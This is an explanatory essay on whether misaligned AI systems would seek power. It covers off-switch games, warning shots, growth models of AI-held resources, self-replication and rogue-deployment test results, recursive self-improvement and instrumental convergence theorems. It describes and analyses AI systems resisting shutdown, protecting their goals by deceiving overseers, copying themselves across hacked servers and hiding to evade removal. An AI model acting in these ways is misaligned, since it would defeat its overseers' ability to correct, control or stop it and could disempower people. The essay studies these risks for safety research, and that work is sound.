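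The result also assumes that the robot's goal is to serve the human. The grid system that sends electricity only to town A has a different goal. An engineer reaching for its off switch gives it no useful information about how to supply town A, and shutdown would only interfere with that goal. The game describes a system that would accept correction, if people could build one, but gives no reason to expect a misaligned system to do so.

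### When the machine knows something the human doesn't

Even a machine that shares the human's goals may have a reason to bypass her if each of them has information that the other lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that helps someone delete files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether the deletion code was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

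| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So under the best policy for both of them, the assistant sometimes acts without permission, even though the human is perfectly rational and they want the same thing.

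Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant loses nothing by always deferring to a human who knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information or letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can make the assistant defer less. This complicates supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. However, the result comes from a one-round game with no penalty for asking the human, so it may not hold in longer interactions.

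One proposed remedy is to give the machine objectives designed to keep it correctable. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of these, including a penalty for any first move that permanently removes future options, and offers a proof that they guarantee the machine accepts correction in an adapted version of the one-round game. The proof applies to machines that have the objectives their designers chose, but Carlsmith's third premise is that giving advanced systems such objectives will be difficult.

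### Warning shots

A system's resistance to correction matters only if the system is capable enough to succeed. A weak system will lose, and its failed attempt will warn people about what they are building. In a 2020 interview that Carlsmith quotes, Garfinkel argued that if progress is gradual, people should notice the problem well before it becomes catastrophic. They would presumably stop building systems that "keep failing in this horrible, confusing way", and they would have time to work on solutions.

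Carlsmith agrees with much of this. If alignment proves to be a problem, he thinks we will plausibly see some *warning shots*, his term for misaligned power-seeking that people see and correct in comparatively weak systems. Experiments in which models resisted shutdown, and some of the incidents of 2026, may already qualify. He also expects people to have better defenses by the time more dangerous systems exist, including help from other AI systems. A serious incident could lead to product recalls, new laws or international bans. Nuclear accidents, for instance, contributed to a large reduction in nuclear power use in countries such as the United States.

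But he thinks relying on warning shots would be too optimistic, partly because they may become rarer as systems become more dangerous. To see why, suppose a system would gain *G* from a successful attempt to take power and lose *L* if people stopped it. It has a reason to try only if its chance of success is above *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*). If it has nine times as much to lose as to gain, that threshold is 90%. A system that judges its chances accurately would then succeed in at least nine of every ten attempts on average, so people would have few failures to learn from.

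The same rule offers some reassurance, because good detection can keep a misaligned system well-behaved while its chances of success are low, and a system that overestimates its chances will give itself away. Garfinkel's argument therefore works best if there is a long period in which systems can see why power is useful but are not yet good at judging when they will get caught. Carlsmith suspects that these two abilities may be closely related, in which case that period could be short or might never occur. A drop in incidents would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that developers had fixed the problem or that their systems had become more careful.

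People might also see a warning and do too little about it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus about climate change in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when Carlsmith wrote his report in 2021. He acknowledges that harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause, which might prompt a faster response. Even so, a company that knows its systems are risky may keep using them because its competitors do.

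Carlsmith thinks correction may well succeed, but he is more worried about scenarios where AI capabilities grow very quickly. People would then have less time between the first clear warnings and the arrival of systems they could no longer stop.

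## How can power lead to more power?

A system that avoids correction can use the power it already has to get more. Carlsmith lists many ways it might do this, several of which involve computing resources. With more computers, it can run many copies of itself, run faster, or train new AI systems. Copies may also share information and coordinate better than groups of people.

In its simplest form, the feedback loop starts when a system gets access to money or computers. It uses them to run more copies of itself, or better systems. These do work that earns money or gains further access, and the system spends the money on more computers.

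The loop grows only if each copy earns more than it costs to run. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of renting the single chip that a small but capable model needs at $1 to $2 an hour. At $1.50 an hour, a copy costs $36 a day. If it earns $54 a day, it has $18 left over, so every two copies can pay for a third and the population grows by 50% a day. If each copy earns exactly $36, the population stays the same size. Earnings would probably fall as more copies competed for the same work, so the 50% growth might not last.

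A second loop involves influence over people. Carlsmith's examples include lobbying, blocking certain kinds of monitoring, spreading mistrust, and helping particular politicians or companies. Even if this influence brings in no money or computers, it makes people less likely to take away what the system has. The system can then use some of what it keeps to gain more influence.

### Growth compared with whose growth?

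A system's power can grow every year without threatening human control, as long as people's power grows just as fast. To see this, let the resources that misaligned AI systems hold against people's wishes grow at a yearly rate *a*, and let the resources that people hold grow at a rate *h*. Each year, the ratio of AI-held to human-held resources is multiplied by

(1 + *a*) ÷ (1 + *h*)

If the AI systems start with 0.1% of all resources and people hold the rest, people have 999 times as much. If the AI systems' resources grow at an annual rate *a* and people's grow at a lower rate *h*, the two will have equal resources after ln 999 ÷ ln[(1 + *a*) ÷ (1 + *h*)] years.

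| Growth of AI-held resources | Growth of human-held resources | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 18 |
| 50% | 40% | 100 |
| 5% | 3% | 359 |
| 3% | 3% | Never |

In the last row, the AI systems double their resources about every 23 years, but their share stays at 0.1% forever. Power therefore leads to more power in the worrying sense only if the systems' resources grow faster than everyone else's.

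The advantage also has to last. In the first row, the AI share is only about 0.7% after five years and 4% after ten, but it reaches 22% after fifteen. If the two growth rates became equal after five years, the share would stay at about 0.7%. Even a permanent advantage may not be enough if it keeps shrinking. For example, if the ratio rose by 46% in the first year, 40% in the second and 36% in the third, and the gains kept shrinking at the same pace, the AI share would level off at about 4%, even though the AI systems would always grow faster than people.

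These rates are only illustrative, and people wouldn't necessarily lose control at parity. A system that controlled weapons or essential infrastructure might take control with far less than half of all resources. People might also keep control with less than half if they could still cut off the system's electricity. The model is useful only for asking what would have to stay true for a small gain to become a large one.

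### What breaks the loop

Carlsmith points out that a system could outperform the best individual workers without outperforming the best human organizations using the best available technology. A system may also lack the means to improve itself. If its developer needed an enormous training run to create it, creating something better could require an even larger one.

Physical bottlenecks slow the loop when a system turns money into computing power. A system can rent existing computers quickly, but somebody has to build new ones, and factories that make advanced chips cost billions of dollars. Some kinds of research need laboratories, workers and experiments that take time no matter how fast the system thinks. Diminishing returns also slow the loop, because a system will usually take the easiest opportunities first.

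Large projects are also harder to hide, so they are more likely to be detected. In the first row of the table, people could cancel the AI systems' whole advantage by finding and removing about 31% of their holdings each year, which would reduce the net growth of those holdings to 3% a year. Through the second feedback loop, the systems could use their influence to cut the removal rate to 20%. Their share would then start growing again, and they would reach parity in about 45 years, even though their influence had earned them nothing directly.

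People might instead find everything at once. If they had a 10% chance each year of finding and removing all the holdings, the chance that any would survive for 18 years would be about 15%. Survival is more likely if a system has spread its copies across many computers, because people are then unlikely to find them all together.

Rival AI systems could get in each other's way, but this protects people only if it slows the systems' combined growth. If ten misaligned systems each started with 0.1% and grew by 50% a year, none would dominate the others, but together they would match people's resources in about 12 years, instead of the 18 that one system would take. People would fare much better if some of the rivals were AI systems that do what people want, because in the model trustworthy AI raises people's own growth rate.

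If safe systems cost more or do less than risky ones, cautious people will be at a competitive disadvantage, which some researchers call an *alignment tax*. The second row of the table shows a case where safety lowers cautious people's annual growth rate by ten percentage points. They would have about a century to find a method that sacrifices less growth, compared with 18 years if they had no safe systems.

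Human coalitions can break the loop by imposing new rules on everyone. A serious incident might lead to recalls, laws and bans that would make the next attempt to gain power harder, which Carlsmith calls a *corrective feedback loop*. He is somewhat encouraged that fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and that people have mostly avoided human cloning for ethical rather than technical reasons. But a coalition can respond only to incidents it sees, and Carlsmith thinks a misaligned system might behave well until other events had weakened people enough to make an attempt worth the risk.

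### Can AI systems copy themselves?

Researchers have tested copying more directly than any other part of the loop. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analyzed a scenario it calls *rogue replication*, in which AI agents outside anyone's control acquire resources, make copies of themselves and evade shutdown. METR suggested that hidden clusters of computers would be difficult to shut down. Its researchers disagreed about whether such agents would ever reach a dangerous scale, and at the time nobody had shown a model completing the whole process.

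In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of tests for the separate skills that replication requires. The tests cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that define a trained model) and computing resources, installing the model on those resources, and keeping access to them. The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider.

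AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computers, and worse at installing themselves and keeping access.

AISI cautions that the tasks are simplified and that the models it tested were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a system would have to complete several steps in a row unnoticed. With a 60% chance of success at each of four independent steps, a system would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI also found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate, which is separate from whether they are able to.

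Later results go further on ability. Air and colleagues, who work at Palisade Research, instructed AI agents to break into a test server and set up a working copy of a model there. They counted only runs in which the agent didn't refuse:

| Model | Release | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
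| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Some models often refused, including GPT-5.4, which did so in 46 of its 82 runs. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so instead of copying themselves they installed a version of Qwen, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. Qwen models did copy themselves, and one that runs on a single chip succeeded in 33% of runs. In a separate demonstration, it spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

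A population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before people remove it. If a model succeeds in 6% of attempts, each copy needs at least 17 attempts to pass that threshold, while at 81% each needs only two. If the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 carried over to real targets, the population could therefore grow with far fewer attempts per copy.

The test results probably wouldn't carry over in full to real networks. Each test server had a single, easily exploited weakness that the agents already knew where to find, and none of the defenses that companies normally use. A real agent would have to search for vulnerable servers with suitable chips, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. A population that doubled every hour would run out of usable machines long before it reached the more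 than 16 million copies that a full day of doubling would produce.

An agent inside an AI company starts with computers and access that an agent on the open internet would have to find. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether such agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust against attempts to find and stop it. METR assessed only agents in use at the time and expected later ones to do better.

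### When developers build the loop themselves

Developers are also deliberately creating a feedback loop by using AI systems to do AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company went from people writing code by hand to agents writing and editing entire files. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

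When developers deliberately make a system more capable, that isn't misaligned power-seeking, and the computers the system uses for this research are still power that developers have delegated to it. A misaligned system also doesn't automatically gain from a better successor, since the successor may have different goals. But if a developer's systems have faulty objectives, the developer's own research loop could give them abilities they would otherwise have had to acquire themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that AI capable of building its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control.

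In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study whether this loop could lead to *self-sustaining acceleration*, which they define as progress that keeps speeding up even if developers don't add any researchers or computers. Their main quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing to train a model of a given ability. The time needed to train a model at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has fallen by a factor of about 700.

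If a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the pace of discovery by more than 1%, progress accelerates. If the pace increases by exactly 1%, growth stays steady, and if it increases by less, the feedback loop fades. In older industries, from farming to computer chips, the increase has been well below 1%, because new ideas become harder to find. In AI research, better algorithms also produce more capable AI systems, which can help find still better algorithms.

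Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of this path as a product of three numbers, which must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself:

- The first is the return on research effort. They set it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year.
- The second is how strongly AI capabilities respond to algorithmic efficiency. They estimate it at about 6.5, measuring capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.
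- The third is how much research effort increases with each additional point on that index. It would have to be greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

They have almost no direct evidence for the third number, so they make a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that a newer model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The product of the three numbers is then a little under 0.6, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

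The engineers' estimate is probably too high, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over a period when the benefit of each point was probably rising, so the latest models may be closer to 15%. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Several of the obstacles that could stop a power-seeking system could also stop this loop. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that picks the apples within easy reach. METR's results on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible are consistent with this comparison. According to The Decoder, people had already made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR then gave six AI models the optimized program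 and up to $10,000 each to improve it further, and they made only small contributions.

Progress can also stall when AI helps with only part of the work. If two steps in training each use half the computing, eliminating the computing for one can at most double overall efficiency, and any further gains must come from the other step. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think temporary "growth spurts" are likely, and that AI could improve quickly at optimizing algorithms but more slowly at most other work.

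Better systems may loosen some of these limits by earning revenue that pays for more chips and data, but politics may tighten them again. Cunningham and colleagues mention that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Decisive strategic advantage

If nothing breaks the loop, one actor could gain what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely. He argued in *Superintelligence* that a single project is more likely to gain this advantage if AI abilities increase very quickly, because its rivals would have little time to catch up.

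Carlsmith notes that the faster progress is, the more power a short lead gives. A developer or an AI system with a six-month lead would be about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival if capabilities double every year, but 64 times as capable if they double every month. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power during a self-sustaining acceleration.

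But the argument for existential risk doesn't require one system to get this far ahead. Carlsmith considers people's position tenuous if nearly all of the most capable systems seek power in misaligned ways and those systems drive and control most scientific, technological and economic growth. Even if the systems were evenly matched, together they would have the lasting growth advantage that the model requires.

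People in that position might try to share power with the systems they could no longer correct. Carlsmith doubts that this would be stable, because systems with long-term goals would still have reasons and opportunities to gain more power. If the systems' share of resources kept growing as in the first row of the table, a treaty that gave people 90% of all resources would leave them with less than half after about six years.

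## Why expect power-seeking when an AI's goals are unknown?

Feedback loops like these matter only if AI systems try to gain power, and nobody knows what goals future systems will have. The instrumental convergence thesis offers a way to predict their behavior anyway, because it is about means that are useful for many different goals.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, compare predicting a highly capable system's behavior to predicting a game of chess against a much stronger program. A weak player can't predict the program's next move but can predict with great confidence that it will win. Likewise, they argue, people can foresee that the system will preserve itself, protect its goals and gather resources, though they may not foresee its particular plans.

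The prediction that most faulty goals lead to power-seeking is attractive because training can go wrong in so many ways. If the prediction is correct, developers can prepare for that one danger without first knowing which faulty goal a system has, and the argument for existential risk doesn't depend on guessing a future system's goal.

### Five means to many ends

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) gives an early list of AI "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". This definition allows for designers to remove them. His list includes self-improvement, self-protection, protecting one's goals from modification, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. Bostrom's five convergent subgoals largely overlap with these drives, and Bostrom's paperclip-making machine can illustrate the reason for each subgoal.

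The paperclip machine has a reason to preserve itself because it predicts that there would be fewer paperclips if someone destroyed it. If a better machine were ready to replace it, its goal of having more paperclips could instead give it a reason to step aside.

The machine has a similar reason to protect its goal. If engineers changed the goal to making as few paperclips as possible, there would probably be fewer paperclips, which is a worse outcome by the goal the machine has now. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that a system could therefore have an incentive to deceive or manipulate people who are trying to fix a mistake in its goal. There may be exceptions, and Omohundro discusses some systems that would want to modify their own goals.

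Better cognition helps a paperclip-making AI find better plans. Better technology lets it make more paperclips from the same steel, and some technologies, such as space travel, let it work in new places. Matter and energy can be turned into paperclips, but also into computers, space probes or defenses, so they would be just as useful to a system whose goal had nothing to do with paperclips.

Self-preservation and goal protection give a system reasons to resist correction, and gains in cognition, technology and resources drive the growth loop. If the thesis is right, the dangers of resistance to correction and the growth loop have a common source and will tend to appear in the same systems.

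Carlsmith argues that if an APS system plans in pursuit of a faulty objective, we should generally expect it to seek power. He treats this as an empirical claim, not a conceptual one. No definition guarantees that a particular system will find a form of power that is within its reach, worth the effort and risk, and better than the alternatives.

### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to express this informal reasoning mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, the agent is in one of a finite number of states at each step, and its action determines the next state, perhaps with some randomness. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent receives as reward each time it visits that state.

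The agent also discounts future rewards. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. An optimal agent follows the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest total discounted reward.

Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many possible reward functions:

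Power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in the current state, V*(s) is the maximum discounted reward an agent can collect starting from that state, and E is the average over the reward functions under consideration. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the current state's reward, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The result is a kind of average reward per future step.

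Suppose an agent can either shut down or go on. Shutting down puts it in a final state that it can never leave. Going on takes it to a junction, where it must choose one of three other final states, A, B or C. Each final state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1.

An agent that has shut down can get only that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average, so the state's power is 1/2. An agent at the junction can pick the highest of three rewards, which is 3/4 on average, so the junction's power is 3/4.

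Now suppose the agent is so patient that only its long-run average reward matters. It should go on if the best of the four final states is A, B or C. Each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so going on is optimal with probability 3/4. With *n* further final states instead of three, the probability is *n* ÷ (*n* + 1), which is 90% for nine states and 99% for 99. These probabilities are the same whether rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 or follow any other continuous distribution, provided that they are all drawn independently from the same one.

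The theorem doesn't need random rewards. Any four different numbers, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. The 10 goes to shutdown in six of them and to A, B or C in the other 18, so three quarters of the assignments make it optimal to go on. Turner and colleagues use "most reward functions" in this sense. They permute a reward function's rewards over the states in every possible way and count how many of the results favor each action.

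The proof starts with an assignment that makes shutdown best. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and A makes going on best instead. Each shutdown-favoring assignment gives a different result when swapped, so at least as many assignments favor going on. Swapping with B and with C gives two more sets of the same size, which explains the ratio of 18 to 6. The general theorem requires the larger set of options to contain at least one relabeled copy of the smaller set, so it guarantees only that at least as many permutations favor the larger set as favor the smaller one.

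Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement but replacing the score with arbitrary rewards. If a ghost kills the player, the game enters a "game over" state that it can't leave, while a living player can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. For most reward functions, an agent that maximizes its average reward should therefore avoid dying immediately. Keeping options open can also be harmless or even welcome. The same reasoning suggests that optimal agents in a room with a vase will tend not to break it immediately, since a broken vase can't be put back together.

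Seeking more power isn't always optimal, though. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The move to the higher-power state is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because for most reward functions it is a detour.

### When the designer chooses the rewards

The 3/4 in the example depends on treating shutdown like any other final state. Suppose the designers instead make sure that shutdown's reward is always between 0.9 and 1, while the rewards of the other three states can still fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability that going on is optimal then drops from 75% to about 14%. If shutdown is the only state with any reward, the probability drops to zero.

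The theorem remains true in both cases, since most permutations of a shutdown-favoring reward function still favor avoiding shutdown. But developers don't choose among the permutations at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorem can't be used to determine how hard it is to find such a function.

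They also caution that they have not proved that superintelligent systems will seek power. Their agents always act optimally and can see the complete state of their environment, while real systems rarely do either. Their results about shutdown also don't extend to acquiring resources. They conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

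*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removes the assumption of optimal behavior. A decision-maker is *retargetable* if changing its goal can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to another. The result covers any procedure that chooses according to the expected utility of outcomes, whether or not it chooses well. In the shutdown example, even an agent that always picked the *worst* final state would avoid shutdown in three quarters of the assignments, because the lowest reward is also more likely to be at A, B or C than at shutdown. The tendency therefore comes from how many outcomes each choice can lead to and requires no particular intelligence.

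### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares address resources directly, partly in response to more optimistic predictions. Some writers had argued that powerful AI systems would behave ethically because cooperation and trade are also useful for many goals. Another had argued that such systems would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant.

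Their model divides the universe into regions. The agent starts with some resources, which it can use to act in any region, and its actions can consume or produce resources. It values each region separately, adds up the values, and chooses the strategy that leads to the final state with the highest total. The agent may not care about some regions at all, so the model can be used to study whether it would leave them untouched.

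Suppose an agent cares only about the number of paperclips in region A, and each paperclip takes one unit of energy to make. It starts with 10 units. In region B, where people live, it could spend 4 units on solar panels that would later produce 9. If it stays out of region B, it makes 10 paperclips. If it builds the panels, it makes 15. It therefore builds them regardless of what happens to the people there, even though it has no desire to harm them.

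Extra resources never make an agent worse off, because it can ignore them, and they make it better off if its best plan requires them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent will take an opportunity to increase its resources unless its goal gives it a specific reason not to. It will trade and cooperate only as long as it gains more that way than by taking the resources by force or other means.

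A goal that includes some concern for people may not be enough to protect them. If the agent valued an undisturbed region B as much as three paperclips, it would still build the panels. It would leave the region alone only if it valued that at more than five paperclips. Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw a similar lesson from their own example, in which a region the agent cares about isn't necessarily safe.

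Much of the result in "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" follows from how the model is set up. The agent always finds the best strategy, cares only about the final state, and can act in each region independently, though the paper admits that this independence is not entirely realistic. "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" claims to confirm Omohundro's and Bostrom's intuitions only to the extent that such simple models apply to reality. The model is useful mainly as an answer to the idea that agents indifferent to people will leave them in peace. Such an agent still has a use for people's resources if taking them uses up less than it gains.

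### Goals that training leaves open

Counting every permutation of a reward function includes many goals that no sensible training process would produce. For example, a system that won races throughout training probably doesn't have the goal of losing them. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore count only goals compatible with training, which are the reward functions under which the trained agent acts optimally in every state it visited during training.

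Training can leave much about an AI's goals uncertain. In the video game CoinRun, developers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level. Its behavior was equally consistent with two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent that enters an unfamiliar situation where it can choose to shut down. It has never visited any of the states it can reach from there, including shutdown, so its training rewards contain no information about them. Permuting the rewards of these states therefore produces another goal that fits the training equally well. By the same swapping argument as before, at least *n* ÷ (*n* + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, where *n* is the number of suitable states it could reach and keep returning to.

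In this model, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, so a state it can revisit has an advantage over shutdown. If γ is 0.9 and the agent can move to another state at once and stay there, each unit of reward in that state is worth as much as 10 units in the shutdown state. The advantage shrinks with distance because the agent has to wait. A state where the agent can stay counts toward *n* only if it is at most 22 moves away when γ is 0.9, or at most 459 moves away when γ is 0.99. More patient agents therefore have more alternatives to shutdown, and avoiding shutdown is better under a larger share of their possible goals.

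The result doesn't require the agent to have learned the training reward as its goal, which answers one objection to the earlier theorem. But it does require the agent to have learned *some* goal, and Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to select any goal in the compatible set. Real training might favor simpler goals, or goals that resemble the ones in human writing. If pursuing those goals usually meant allowing shutdown, the agent would usually allow it, even if those goals made up a tiny share of the set.

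It is also a strong assumption that the new situation is entirely unfamiliar. A developer could include many shutdowns in training and reward the agent for accepting them. The swapping argument would then no longer apply directly, because changing the shutdown reward might produce a goal that didn't fit the training. The agent might still resist shutdown in situations unlike any it had seen. Krakovna and Kramar invite further work on how far their assumptions hold.

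### What power means for a random agent

The philosopher Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats the thesis more generally, without assuming that goals take the form of discounted rewards. In his model, an agent makes a series of choices, chance events may intervene, and the process ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A *random agent* maximizes the expected value of a utility function drawn at random. The draw cannot favor any outcome in advance or exclude any region of possible utility functions, and the agent cannot be indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney assumes nothing else about its goals.

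An agent's options in this model are the probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. More power means a wider range of such options, but "wider" could mean several things. Tarsney compares four definitions and asks how often a random agent would choose the more powerful of two positions:

| The more powerful position offers | A random agent's choice |
|---|---|
| Every option in the other position, and more | More likely to choose it than the other |
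| Options that extend beyond the other position's in every direction | Certain to choose it (probability 1) |
| Every option in the other position and more, after relabeling outcomes | At least as likely to choose it as the other |
| Options that extend beyond the other position's in every direction, after relabeling outcomes | More likely to choose it than the other |

These results support several items on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. A destroyed agent can have no further effect on the world. A surviving agent could get roughly the same result by doing nothing, and it has other options as well. Free information can't reduce an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing resources may extend its options in every direction, but only if they improve its chances whatever its goal. Tarsney calls this condition an idealization.

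Real choices rarely fit the definitions that don't allow relabeling, since most actions give up some possibilities in exchange for others. Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will tend to choose. To see why, suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and must choose between two powers. The power to *veto* lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The power to *promote* lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

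An agent that is easy to please finds three of the outcomes perfect (utility 1) and the fourth terrible (utility 0). It should veto the fourth, which guarantees a perfect outcome, because promoting one of its favorites would leave a 1/6 chance of the terrible one. An agent that is hard to please values only one outcome. It should promote that outcome, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success instead of the 1/3 it would get from the veto. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, nobody can say which power a random agent will prefer.

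The problem matters less if an agent could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent in the model would prefer anything else, and Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Even so, an agent might not think the attempt worth the risk. Suppose success is worth almost 1 on a utility scale from 0 to 1, and failure is worth 0. An agent that expects 0.4 without seeking power should try if its chance of success is above about 40%, but one that expects 0.95 should try only if its chance is above about 95%.

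Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of systems with a good chance of gaining overwhelming power. It may be of relatively little use for predicting behavior in a world like today's, where even the most powerful actors face strong rivals and seeking power is risky and uses up resources. That would weaken the argument for expecting power-seeking in Carlsmith's more gradual scenarios, in which many systems compete and none gets close to absolute power.

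An agent can also have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested, so every one of them has absolute power over the order. Conflict becomes likely when agents want different things and won't give way. Neither Tarsney nor Turner and colleagues establish exactly when seeking power would lead an agent to disempower others, though human disempowerment is what makes power-seeking an existential risk.

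### From many goals to one system

Each of these theorems shows that goals in a specified set tend to favor power. For Turner and colleagues, the set contains the permutations of a reward function. For Krakovna and Kramar, it contains the goals that fit an agent's training, and for Tarsney, the utility functions that an even-handed lottery could produce. If a particular system's goal is not like a random draw from the set, the share of goals in the set that favor power does not give the probability that the system will seek power.

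Suppose training produces a goal that permits shutdown in 90% of cases and a random goal in the other 10%. In the example with three final states besides shutdown, the system would avoid shutdown with a probability of 10% × 3/4, or 7.5%. With 999 such states instead of three, the probability would rise only to about 10%. Adding more states can't raise it above 10%, but a less reliable training process can.

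The theorems don't cover that reliability, so Tarsney adds two assumptions, which he doesn't defend. One is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its final goals, so a very capable system won't automatically be benevolent or averse to power. The other is that developers will find it hard to be confident before deployment that they have given a system the right goals. Given both, a default tendency to seek power is a reason not to be extremely confident that a new system lacks it. Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent system would be more than enough to worry about.

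That is a reason for caution under uncertainty, but evidence about a particular system can outweigh it. Thorstad objects that facts about permuted goals reveal little about an agent acting on its actual goal. Developers who know how they trained a system and have watched it in many situations know something about its goals. If it has repeatedly accepted shutdown when it had something to lose, they have less reason to rely on the share of all possible goals that would have led it to resist. These observations should reassure them much less if the system could tell it was being tested.

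## Would AI systems seek enough power to cause a catastrophe?

A system can find power useful without wanting very much of it. Thorstad separates three claims that advocates of the power-seeking argument often run together:

- *Goal realization:* power would help agents achieve their goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal pursuit:* a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
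- *Catastrophic goal pursuit:* a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Carlsmith's argument depends on catastrophic goal pursuit. Thorstad uses the example of money to show that this is a much stronger claim than goal realization. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He sometimes compromises on these values, but he wouldn't abandon them even for a very large gain. Most people want some money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people would fail, but also because they find world domination unappealing.

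The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that a state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about their people. Similarly, AI systems might want some power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction.

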